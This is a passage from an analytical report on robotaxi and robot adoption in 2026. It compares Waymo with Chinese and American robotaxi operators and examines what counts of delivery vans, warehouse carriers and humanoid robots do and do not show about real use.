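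The most useful figure would be the profit of one established city, ideally San Francisco, after paying for its cars, depots, cleaning and remote staff. A few years of results would show whether the margin holds as the fleet grows, but Waymo doesn't publish them. Among public figures, the share of miles with a passenger and the number of rides per car are the most useful, because they come largely from state filings and bear directly on cost. Revenue estimates are less useful, because Waymo can raise revenue by adding cars that lose money. Alphabet's Other Bets results are the least informative about rides, though they set an upper limit on Waymo's losses, apart from any costs that Alphabet keeps outside the segment.

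On this evidence, Waymo probably covers the running costs of its rides in San Francisco and has some money left over toward the cost of the cars. Whether it covers running costs in Los Angeles is doubtful, and it very likely doesn't in the cities where it opened in 2026.

### Whether density will fix the losses

Supporters reply that transport networks always lose money at first, because a company has to put cars all over a city before it has the riders to fill them. As riders arrive, the nearest car gets closer, waits shorten, more people use the service, and each car spends more of the day carrying paying riders. On this view, companies are losing money in 2026 because they are still building dense networks, and empty miles should fall as ridership grows.

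The record up to the end of 2025 partly supports this argument. Drives to pick-ups and waits between passengers shortened as the fleet grew, but density seems to have brought most of its gains very early. The share of miles with a passenger rose by more than 12 percentage points in the first five months, when the service was tiny, and by only about 7 points in the next twenty, when trips multiplied many times over. It then stayed between 55 and 57 percent for the second half of 2025.

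Greater density also has little left to improve. Cars drove about a mile to each pick-up in June 2026, so halving that distance would save half a mile out of 6.7. Most empty driving happens before any rider has asked for a car, and that part has never fallen steadily. Waymo could reduce it by parking more of its waiting cars if it found space near its riders, but that depends more on real estate and dispatching than on density.

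The third quarter is harder for supporters to explain. They can argue that Waymo was spreading its fleet over a larger area, which is consistent with the longer drives to pick-ups. Launches in new cities cannot explain the quarter, because the figures cover only California, where San Diego opened in September with a few dozen cars.

Daily swings in demand also make it harder to profit from a larger fleet. Sacra reports that ride-hailing demand peaks at about four times its lowest level, and that Waymo has kept its fleets small to serve mainly the busy hours. Uber's drivers go home when demand falls, but Waymo's cars keep losing value overnight. A fleet five times as large would have to earn money in the quieter hours too, so Sacra's estimated margins for San Francisco may partly reflect the small size of Waymo's fleet there.

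There is no reason to expect that packing cars closer together would reduce the need for remote assistance. The number of stops per mile did not change between the two quarters, and only better software would lower it. Remote assistance costs about $1.50 a ride or less, so it is not what keeps Waymo from making a profit.

Waymo's two largest markets offer evidence that a dense fleet is not enough to keep cars busy. Los Angeles has a much denser fleet than the Bay Area, but Sacra estimates that each car there gives about half as many rides. Ridership in Los Angeles may catch up, since the service opened there a year later. If it does not, Waymo's cars will remain underused despite a dense network in the second-largest American city.

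## Whether other robotaxi operators show the same growth

Idle cars in Los Angeles and closed freeways may be specific to Waymo. If robotaxis in general are taking off, companies with different cars, cities and backers should be growing too. The main ones to compare are three Chinese operators (Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide) and two American ones (Tesla and Zoox). All five are expanding, but few of their figures measure the same thing as Waymo's paid rides.

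### Apollo Go before and after Wuhan

Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the only one of the five with ride counts close to Waymo's. It gave more than 10 million driverless rides in 2025, against Waymo's 15 million. Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a best week of over 300,000. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, with a best week of over 350,000 in March. The weekly average therefore fell from about 259,000 rides to 249,000. The Lunar New Year holiday, when many people leave the big cities, may explain the drop.

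Baidu describes its quarterly counts as "fully driverless operational rides", so they exclude rides with an attendant aboard. Its other figures don't carry that label. "Total rides", which rose by more than 120 percent in the year to the first quarter, and the 22 million rides it had counted by April seem to include attended rides, and the weekly peaks may too. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said that driverless rides alone were growing at a triple-digit rate, which means they at least doubled in a year. Waymo's rides doubled over roughly the same period. Baidu does not disclose how many of its passengers paid.

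On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan, the service's largest driverless market. Police suspected a system fault and reported no injuries. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that one passenger called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Apollo Go stopped offering rides across the city the next day.

After the Baidu outage, regulators stopped issuing new licences nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so no Chinese operator could add cars, start a test project or enter a new city. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. The second freeze lasted until an industry-wide review ended in late June, and regulators then gradually resumed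 issuing licences, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported.

California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 left Waymo free to expand, but in China a fault at one company stopped its competitors from expanding too. The growth of the three Chinese firms therefore does not provide three independent tests of whether adoption is taking off.

Apollo Go has only partly resumed service in Wuhan after an outage. By early August people could hail its cars in three districts, all away from the busy centre. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that riders in one district got cars easily, while in another the app accepted requests but no car came. Before the outage the Wuhan service covered 3,000 square kilometres and peaked at 20 rides per car per day, and FintecDaily described each car there as profitable. Baidu had not publicly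 explained the fault by September.

Baidu stopped publishing total ride counts after its first-quarter results, released in May. In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) gave cities and kilometres instead. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen about 170 percent in three months, but did not give the starting number. The number of cities rose from 27 in May to 28 in August and 30 in October, while the largest market was shut or barely open. The count includes places such as London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go is only testing.

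Distance is the best remaining measure. Apollo Go's running total passed 330 million kilometres by mid-May, 350 million by mid-August and 390 million by the end of October. That is about 20 million kilometres in three months, then about 40 million in two and a half. Baidu rounds these totals down, but the change is too large to be explained by rounding, so driving clearly picked up. It is unknown how much of that driving was driverless. Baidu used to report driverless kilometres separately (240 million of the 350 million in August) but omitted the split in November. Some of the cars that reappeared in Wuhan in July had safety drivers.

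Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres worldwide from July to September, or 21 million miles. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone.

Baidu does not regularly publish Apollo Go's fleet size, revenue or losses, but its ride counts imply a minimum fleet size. A week of 350,000 rides is 50,000 a day, which would take 2,500 cars at Wuhan's peak rate of 20 rides per car per day. Even if every car gave 33 rides a day, the most WeRide reports for any single car, Apollo Go would need about 1,500. The Straits Times' description of "hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities" is therefore too low, unless it means hundreds in each city.

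### Pony.ai's revenue per car

Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, up from 1,975 three months earlier, according to *小马智行三季报* from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. It added about 264 cars a month, slightly more than Waymo did in its fastest recent stretch. It needs another 732 to reach its year-end target of 3,500. The quarter began just as regulators were lifting the freeze, so some of the added cars may have been waiting for permits.

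Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165 percent in a year to $17.8 million, and that its fare revenue rose nearly 400 percent. The percentages differ because robotaxi revenue includes more than fares. Under what Pony.ai calls joint deployment, a partner buys the cars and helps run them, while Pony.ai supplies the technology and collects licence and service fees. Pony.ai records revenue when it delivers cars to a partner, even if nobody has ridden in them yet. If deliveries stopped, revenue could fall while rides were rising.

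Pony.ai does not publish the split, but the growth rates limit it. A year earlier, robotaxi revenue was $17.8 million ÷ 2.65, or about $6.7 million. Call the fares within that F. Fares are now about 5F, so the rest of the revenue went from 6.7 − F to 17.8 − 5F. Deliveries to partners also grew, so if nothing else in that remainder shrank, the second amount is at least as large as the first:

17.8 − 5F ≥ 6.7 − F, which gives F ≤ 2.8

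Fares were therefore at most about $2.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and at most about $14 million a year later. The nearly fivefold growth started from at most about $30,000 a day across the whole company.

Pony.ai's fleet averaged about 2,370 cars over the quarter, so its total robotaxi revenue works out to $82 per car per day, of which fares were at most $64. Sacra's estimates for Waymo imply about $300. Chinese taxi fares are much lower than American ones, which explains some of the gap, and some of Pony.ai's cars were probably idle or working for partners who kept the fares. So $64 is a poor measure of how many rides a working car gives.

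Robotaxi revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, while the end-of-quarter fleet grew 40 percent. Revenue per car rose only about 5 percent, so nearly all of the growth came from having more cars.

Pony.ai's net loss more than doubled to 914 million yuan ($136 million), mainly because its investments fell in value, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Its adjusted loss, which leaves out such items, narrowed by 14 percent to $48.9 million. Operating expenses rose 3 percent while company-wide revenue rose 75 percent. Pony.ai also paid 19 percent less per car to renew the insurance on its newest model. This is modest evidence that its costs are growing more slowly than its business, though about 40 percent of its revenue came from self-driving trucks.

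Foreign launches have added little ridership so far. Between 8 April and the end of October, Pony.ai's cars in Zagreb drove more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand trips, perhaps a few dozen a day. Zagreb will still count towards the target of 20 cities by the end of the year.

### WeRide's rides and where its money comes from

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, up 26 percent from a quarter earlier, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its total of about 4,100 highly automated vehicles also includes buses and street sweepers.

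WeRide's robotaxis in China each averaged 21 rides a day from July to September, in the same range as Waymo's cars. WeRide also announced that its Guangzhou service had reached positive unit economics, meaning that a car there brings in more than it costs to run. It did not publish the profit per car, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026).

The figure of 21 rides a day per car is hard to reconcile with WeRide's revenue. Robotaxi revenue rose 204 percent on the year and passed 100 million yuan (about $15 million) for the first time, but more than 90 percent of it came from abroad. That leaves roughly 10 million yuan for China. WeRide had an average of about 1,500 robotaxis outside the Middle East during the quarter, most of them presumably in China. At 21 rides a day each, they would have given 2.9 million rides and earned about 3.5 yuan, or 50 cents, per ride. Either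 the average covers only a much smaller group of cars that were in service, or the rides were nearly free, or someone else kept the fares.

Abroad, local partners pay for the cars and run the service, while WeRide provides the driving system and remote support. WeRide's Middle East fleet grew from about 400 cars at the end of July to about 600 three months later. Ninety million yuan divided by 500 cars is about $27,000 per car in a quarter, almost the same as Sacra's estimates imply for a Waymo car.

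Fares probably explain little of that. By August, all operators' robotaxis in Dubai had together driven over 4 million kilometres and completed 7,613 passenger trips, The Road to Autonomy reported. That is about 525 kilometres per trip, compared with about 11 for Waymo in California in June. WeRide's largest Middle Eastern market may be much busier than Dubai, but most of the overseas money more likely comes from partners paying for vehicles and technology before there are many riders.

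WeRide is also spending heavily. Its research costs were 1.45 times its revenue in the third quarter, and its adjusted loss widened by 22 percent to $50.2 million. The reported loss stayed flat only because departing employees gave up share awards that the company had already counted as a cost. 凤凰网 calculated that WeRide's cash and short-term investments fell by 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that pace the money would last about 17 months. WeRide's finance chief says it will last more than four years. That could be true if WeRide moved some of the money into longer-term investments, but the company did not publish its operating cash flow for the quarter.

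### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's ride-hailing service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a Tesla employee in the driver's seat. The company holds neither a self-driving test permit from the DMV nor a robotaxi permit from the CPUC. It operates under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine companies use, and does not have to file the quarterly reports on trips, miles and safety that Waymo must file. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in California.

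The name of Tesla's Robotaxi service causes confusion. In July a San Francisco television station announced that the service had reached the city's airport, but the car had a driver and operated under a limousine permit. Uber has offered rides with drivers for years, and including such rides in a count of driverless rides would inflate it.

Tesla and Waymo both have permission to run paid driverless rides in the Las Vegas area. Tesla was also preparing to put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin in September.

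Zoox is closer to Waymo, since California allows it to test without a driver. But its San Francisco rides, which it offers under a CPUC pilot permit, are free, so they aren't included in counts of paid rides. Zoox charged its first fares in Las Vegas in August 2026. A federal exemption granted in July 2026 allows it to deploy up to 2,500 of its purpose-built vehicles a year commercially. Waymo took fifteen months to add 2,000 cars, so the exemption would let Zoox grow as fast as Waymo has, if it can build the vehicles and find the riders.

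WeRide holds a Californian pilot permit too, for San José and its surroundings, but may not carry the general public there.

### The operators side by side

The table includes only figures that match closely in definition and date. A blank means that the operator has no figure that fits.

| Operator | Driverless rides, 2025 | Robotaxis, September 2026 | Robotaxis, around 1 November 2026 | Robotaxi revenue, July–September 2026 | Adjusted loss of whole company, July–September 2026 |
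|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 million | at least 3,800 | about 4,000 | | |
| Apollo Go | over 10 million | | | | |
| Pony.ai | | 2,768 | | $17.8 million | $48.9 million |
| WeRide | | | over 2,300 | about $15 million | $50.2 million |
| Tesla | | | | | |
| Zoox | | | | | |

For both companies, the revenue column combines fares with payments from partners. The table omits rides per car per day because the companies seem to count different sets of cars.

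The take-off looks most industry-wide when measured by fleet size. Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go together had roughly 11,000 robotaxis in the autumn, assuming Apollo Go had 1,500 to 2,500 of them. Goldman Sachs counted about 7,000 worldwide in 2025. If that was the year-end figure, the total has been doubling about every 15 months, much slower than the eight-month doubling that the bank's 2030 forecast requires. Apollo Go would need about 7,500 cars to bring the total up to the forecast's pace, though Tesla, Zoox and the smaller Chinese firms, which the total leaves out, would make up some of the difference.

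New companies are still entering. Momenta received one of the first permits after the Chinese freeze, for trials in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026) reported that the carmaker Xpeng began carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in November, eight months after it started with a safety operator at the wheel. Its chairman called this "a key step toward fully driverless operations", so Xpeng does not yet claim to be fully driverless.

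Ride counts are a harder test than fleet size, because an operator can add cars before it has passengers for them. Apollo Go passed this test until March 2026, when it was giving well over half as many rides as Waymo and growing at least as fast, with different cars in a different country. This is the best evidence that Waymo's growth was not unique to one company. No other operator has published a ride total for the months since then that can be compared with Waymo's, and Waymo's own rides in California dipped over the summer.

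Pony.ai and WeRide provide a different kind of evidence for adoption. Their partners are spending their own money on robotaxis, and unlike the cars ordered in 2018, these are arriving. But the partners are spending because they expect riders in the future, and the known trip counts in Zagreb and Dubai are tiny.

The Wuhan outage is evidence against one part of the case for a take-off, the expectation that regulators will steadily grow more accepting as robotaxis drive more. Apollo Go had driven more than 300 million kilometres when its cars stopped, yet a fault on a single evening shut it out of most of its largest market for four months and held up the whole Chinese industry for about three.

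## What counts of warehouse, delivery and humanoid robots show

Makers of mobile robots other than robotaxis mostly publish counts of machines. Neolix, a Chinese maker of driverless delivery vans, has more than 30,000 vehicles, nearly three times the combined robotaxi fleets of Waymo, Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Makers of humanoid robots shipped about as many in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Even counts this large are not enough to show that robotics has taken off, because a robot can be counted long before it does any work, and some robots never do much.

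### From an order to unaided work

A customer orders a robot, and the maker builds and ships it. Someone then has to install it, which can mean mapping a building, connecting the robot to other software and training staff. After that, the customer may use it every day, occasionally or not at all. The last step is for the robot to work without help, since even a robot in daily use may need a person to finish the job.

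Companies announce figures for different stages of adoption, from potential deployments to robots in use. In October 2026 Neolix signed a distribution agreement with the Malaysian conglomerate Sunway that covered only "potential deployments", according to Browning (2026), in *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*. The Chinese robot maker Unitree announced its 2025 humanoid shipments and said its orders were even higher, CGTN (2026) reported. Most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

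Counting robots at an early step, such as orders, overstates adoption partly because some never reach the later steps. If 80% made it through each of four steps (shipment, installation, daily use and unaided work), 1,000 orders would produce about 410 robots working unaided (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Delay has a similar effect even if no machine drops out. Suppose that the total number of robots shipped multiplies by g each year, and that each robot starts work L years after it ships. The robots at work today are the ones that had shipped L years ago, so

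share of shipped robots at work = g^(−L)

| Growth in total shipped | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent a year | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Doubling each year | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Quadrupling each year | 71% | 50% | 25% |

The growth rate in the top row is close to that of factory robots, whose worldwide stock grew 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). For a mature product like that, shipments are a good guide to how many machines are in use. But when the total shipped quadruples in a year, a normal six-month delay between shipment and first use could leave half the machines not yet working. Shipments therefore overstate use most in the markets that people watch for signs of a take-off.

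Running totals also include machines that customers have stopped using. If a customer returns a hundred robots or leaves them in storage, the maker's count of robots built or shipped stays the same.

### Warehouse carriers in the federation's statistics

The International Federation of Robotics counts warehouse carriers as professional service robots, a category of robots for trained staff that excludes household machines such as vacuum cleaners. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, up 21 percent. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in the same year, up 11 percent.

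The federation's figure of 117,500 transport robots includes warehouse robots as well as robots that carry meals in restaurants, supplies in hospitals, containers in harbours and parcels along streets.

For *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the International Federation of Robotics had data on 294 of the 944 service robot producers it knew of, from questionnaires, annual reports and other public documents. Fifty-one of the 294 had not sold anything yet. The federation doesn't scale the sample up to the whole industry, so its totals are minimums. The set of companies changes from year to year (the 2026 edition covers 238), and the federation strongly discourages joining figures from different editions into a series.

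For example, the 2025 edition put 2024 sales of transport robots at 102,900, as van der Hoeven (2025) reported in *IFR*, and the next edition put 2025 sales at 117,500. Anyone who calculated growth from the two press releases would get 14 percent, a third lower than the federation's own 21 percent. The federation's figure is better because it compares the same companies in both years. It implies that the companies in the newer sample sold about 97,000 transport robots in 2024.

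Several of the federation's definitions also affect what the count means:

- A carrier that follows markers along a fixed path is an "automated guided vehicle" and doesn't count as a robot, since it can't choose its own route. A warehouse that replaced guided carriers with ones that navigate freely would add to robot sales even if it moved no more goods.
- When a robot arm rides on a mobile platform, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. Adding the two sets of statistics together would count the machine twice.
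- For rented robots the federation uses the size of the supplier's rental fleet, meaning the robots "available for service". A rented robot between customers still counts.
- Self-driving passenger vehicles don't count at all, because the federation regards them as part of the car industry. It does include street delivery robots, though it acknowledges that they face similar challenges.

The last rule means that nobody can use these statistics to check whether robotaxis are growing in step with other robots.

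The federation counts only units, so its statistics also don't show what share of warehouse work robots do. When a carrier robot brings a shelf to a worker, the worker no longer has to walk but still has to pick the items. If walking takes half of a picker's day and carriers remove all of it, they do half the work and each person can pick twice as much. If the same carriers serve only a fifth of the building, they do a tenth of the work. The company would have bought the same kind of robot in both cases, and perhaps the same number if it had bought ahead of its needs. Calculating the share would require dividing the number of items that robots moved or picked by the total number that passed through the building. This is harder because the federation puts robots that pick, pack and stack goods in its industrial statistics and robots that carry goods in its service statistics.

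### Delivery robots on the pavement

Serve Robotics runs small delivery robots in the United States for apps such as DoorDash and Grubhub. It had 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals in autumn 2026, according to NewsBreak's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $2.8 million, more than four times that of a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for the year to $12 million.

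Serve's quarterly revenue of $2.8 million, spread over 2,000 robots and 92 days, is about $15 per robot per day. Waymo takes in roughly $300 per car per day, by Sacra's estimates. Serve's revenue includes advertising on the sides of the robots, which grew nearly 80 percent in a quarter, and fees from companies that use its technology. At an assumed fee of $5 per delivery, the average robot made at most about three deliveries a day, even if all of that revenue came from deliveries. Some of the 2,000 robots may have arrived late in the quarter, which would raise the figure for the rest.

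Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors that daily deliveries through DoorDash and Grubhub had more than tripled between the end of June and the end of September. Some of that increase came from a change in where orders originate, since he also said those partners' share of all Serve's deliveries had more than doubled. If their deliveries tripled while their share doubled, Serve's total deliveries grew by 50 percent (3 ÷ 2 = 1.5), which would still be fast growth for three months. Kashani gave both increases as "more than", so the true rise could be well above or below 50 percent.

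Other figures from the call need similar care. The robots completed 99.9 percent of deliveries, counted from pick-up, so orders that no robot accepted don't lower the rate. Deliveries that a remote worker had to rescue don't lower it either, and Kashani mentioned the cost of the staff who support the robots. Miles per delivery rose 7 percent from the previous quarter, which he presented as a gain in range, but the increase could equally reflect more driving without an order, as with Waymo's empty miles.

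Serve also reported that its "fleet margin" improved by more than 100 percentage points in one quarter. A margin can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have been negative in the second quarter, meaning the fleet cost more to run than it earned, and it may still be negative. The improvement is evidence that costs are falling, since the company also cut the outside cost of deploying robots each day by 75 percent, but the margin started from a very low level.

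### Driverless vans in China

Chinese delivery vans make a better comparison with robotaxis, because they drive on public roads in large numbers. Neolix (2026) announced in late June that its 21,000 deployed vans had driven more than 170 million kilometres. By late October, Browning reported, it had more than 30,000 vans, which had driven more than 260 million kilometres. The fleet grew by about 43 percent in four months, a pace that would double it in less than eight. Goldman Sachs expects the world's robotaxi fleet to keep doubling about that fast until 2030.

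Based on the two announcements, an average fleet of about 25,500 vans drove about 90 million kilometres in about 120 days, or about 29 kilometres per van per day. Neolix rounds its totals, so the true figure could be between about 26 and 33.

| | Neolix | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, autumn 2026 | over 30,000 | about 4,000 |
| Cities | over 320 | about 15 |
| Distance driven, late June to late October | about 90 million km | about 100 million km |
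| Distance per vehicle per day | about 29 km | about 210 km |
| Cost of a vehicle | under $15,000 to make | about $150,000 (Jaguar) |

(Waymo's distances come from the earlier estimate of 190 million miles a year, and its vehicle cost is a rumoured price.)

Neolix operates in more cities than Waymo and has more than six times as many vehicles, but the two fleets drove about the same distance.

A van that drives 29 kilometres a day may still be a good purchase, since it costs a tenth as much as a Jaguar robotaxi. Delivery vans also spend much of the day parked at a kerb or loading bay, and a short trip with a full load can be worth more than a long one with a single parcel. Distance is therefore a poor measure of a van's value to its owner, but it is a fair way to check the claim that 30,000 driverless vehicles make up a bigger transport system than 4,000.

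Neolix also rents out vans by the trip in a service it first tried in mid-2025 with the Chinese haulage app Didi Freight. Neolix (2026) announced that the service had handled more than 1.5 million orders over 40 million kilometres by the end of March 2026. That is about 27 kilometres per order, presumably including empty driving. The average van in the whole fleet drives about that far in a day.

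Qingdao, where the service began, had more than 6,500 orders on its busiest days. Neolix's largest single-city fleet was just over 2,000 vans in June. If that fleet is in Qingdao and all its vans took on-demand work, each handled about three orders a day at the peak. The estimate is loose because the service may have had fewer vans in March, which would mean more orders for each.

Will Zhao, Neolix's executive president, expects the same feedback loop from driving data as Waymo's supporters do. Neolix has better evidence of falling costs than Waymo does. In 2025 it said a van cost less than 100,000 yuan to make, down from an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 yuan in 2021. At least part of that drop came from cheaper sensors and computers, which would have become cheaper even without Neolix's data.

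The vans replace the driver, but someone still has to load them, unload them and hand over the goods, whereas robotaxi passengers get in and out by themselves. If a courier rides along or meets each van, the vans may save little labour.

Zelos, Neolix's main rival, raised more than $300 million in February 2026, and in October it announced permits in Singapore and Malaysia. *Zelos Secures Singapore's First RoboVan Commercial Operating License* (Sia, 2026) reports that Zelos had become the only van supplier approved for driverless commercial service in Singapore. The Malaysian permit covers a six-month test on one route of about 22 kilometres in Cyberjaya, according to *Zelos begins six-month RoboVan public-road trial in Malaysia* (Monika, 2026). Either permit could add a country to a company's list, though only the Singapore permit allows commercial service. Neolix's count of countries rose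 from "more than 15" to "more than 20" over the summer, and its own work in Malaysia was still a trial.

Zelos's fleet figures may also jump because of a merger. Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, agreed in January to invest in Zelos and merge its own self-driving unit into it. Any vans that come with the unit would raise Zelos's total, even if no new vans had entered service.

### A fleet that grows while each robot does less

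These counts can mislead even if every robot is on the street. For example, a hypothetical delivery company starts with 500 robots that each make 10 deliveries a day. A year later it has 2,000 robots, with the extra 1,500 in new neighbourhoods. The table gives two versions of that year.

| | At the start | A year later, version A | A year later, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in old neighbourhoods | 500 | 500 | 500 |
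| Deliveries per robot per day there | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Robots in new neighbourhoods | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Deliveries per robot per day there | – | 2 | 4 |
| Total deliveries per day | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Average per robot per day | 10 | 4 | 4 |

In both versions, the company can truthfully announce that its fleet has quadrupled and its deliveries have risen 60 percent. But deliveries per robot have fallen 60 percent. If each robot costs $25 a day to run, the cost per delivery has risen from $2.50 to $6.25.

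The two versions have very different prospects, however. In version A, customers in the old neighbourhoods are as keen as ever, and those in the new neighbourhoods have barely started ordering. If the new neighbourhoods catch up, the same fleet will make 20,000 deliveries a day. In version B, customers in the old neighbourhoods have lost interest, and those in the new neighbourhoods may too once the novelty wears off. Outsiders who have only the totals can't tell which version is true. They would need figures for robots that have been in one place for at least a year, as with Waymo's older cities.

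Buying robots ahead of demand can be a sensible strategy or a costly mistake, so the fleet count measures how confident the company and its investors are.

### Humanoid robots

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the same year differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they are based on different definitions of a humanoid.

| Who counted | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | about 7,000 |
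| Omdia | 2025 | 13,000 |
| Counterpoint | 2025 | 16,000 |
| Xinhua | 2025 | about 18,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | January–June 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | January–June 2026 | 22,000 |
| Counterpoint | July–September 2026 | over 16,000 |

The federation counts only robots that are taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial and professional work. The research firm Omdia's total includes 5,100 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot, whose range includes smaller models and some on wheels, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Another research firm, IDC, found that only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots that year were full-size, CGTN reported. The Xinhua total is calculated from its report that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoids, about eight in ten of those shipped worldwide.

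Counterpoint and Omdia seem to have counted the same robots at the same step, although Counterpoint called its 2025 total of 16,000 "installations" (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which suggests a later step than shipment. Counterpoint gave AgiBot about 31 percent of that total, or about 5,000 robots, which is nearly the same as Omdia's count of AgiBot's shipments.

El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree just over 7,000. Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, which helps AgiBot's total, and considers itself the leader among robots with legs. Unitree had advertised a total of 18,000 two-legged robots built. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026),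 so on Counterpoint's numbers it had shipped about 12,600 by the end of June and perhaps 15,000 by the end of August. Unitree probably still had a few thousand of the 18,000.

Unitree's prospectus for its stock-market listing also shows the small-base effect. Of the 5,632 humanoids the company sold over three years, more than 5,500 shipped in 2025, which leaves at most about 130 for the two years before. Its humanoid shipments therefore grew at least fortyfold in 2025. Over the same three years, Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots, about six times as many.

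Humanoid shipments have kept growing from a larger base. The title of Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) implies that shipments nearly quadrupled, although El Diario Web reported that they had tripled. At this pace, if humanoids started work six months after shipment, about half of those shipped so far would not yet be working, even if customers eventually used every one.

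Customers are paying for the robots. AgiBot's revenue was 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and close to 2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) per robot shipped in both periods, so the company doesn't seem to have grown by giving robots away. Unitree's revenue rose 56 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while its humanoid shipments at least doubled. Either its humanoids got cheaper or its four-legged robots sold less well, so humanoid shipments overstate how fast the company's sales grew.

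### Who bought the humanoids

Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 best shows what customers wanted the robots for. The last column applies Counterpoint's percentages to the 22,000 robots shipped.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Producing training data, and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
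| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Other | 2.7% | 600 |

Factories and warehouses took about 3,900 humanoid robots in six months. Factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time, so the humanoid count was a little over 1 percent as large. Many of the humanoids were there for trials. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, and that Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

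WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70 percent of shipments in the same half-year, up from about 50 percent. This is probably consistent with Counterpoint's count, in which entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70.3 percent. Smart Analytics Global probably classes entertainment robots, such as those that dance in shows, as commercial. Reading the 70 percent as the share of robots in factories would therefore overstate that share by a factor of four.

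Similarly, IDC (2026) found that more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Even at the highest estimate of 18,000 humanoids, fewer than 2,700 were used for anything else. The federation's count of 7,000 full-size humanoids for professional work is much larger, most likely because it classifies robots by their makers' intended use.

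Unitree's most reliable customers are universities and other researchers, and most other buyers want its robots "for show" in shops, at tourist sites and in exhibitions, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). Its four-legged robots have more industrial customers, who use them to inspect power grids, subway tunnels and gas pipelines. Many of the Chinese orders in 2025, which totaled 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned companies, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the bank Morgan Stanley, and the Chinese government warned of a bubble. Unitree describes large-scale commercial adoption as uncertain in its prospectus, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026).

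Some robots produce training data by performing movements that are recorded for other robots to learn from. Demand for these robots depends on the belief that humanoids will be useful later, so their sales measure investment in the technology. They make up more than a quarter of the market, and their sales could fall quickly if that belief weakened.

The market changed in the third quarter, but it did not shift towards factories. UBTech, another Chinese maker, raised its share of shipments from 4.4 percent in the first half to 19.8 percent, or from about 1,000 robots in six months to about 3,200 in three. It accounted for more than half of the industry's increase over the average first-half quarter. A new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, tours and exhibitions contributed to UBTech's growth. AgiBot's shipments were about level, at 4,600. One theme-park operator, Chimelong, expects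 to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year.

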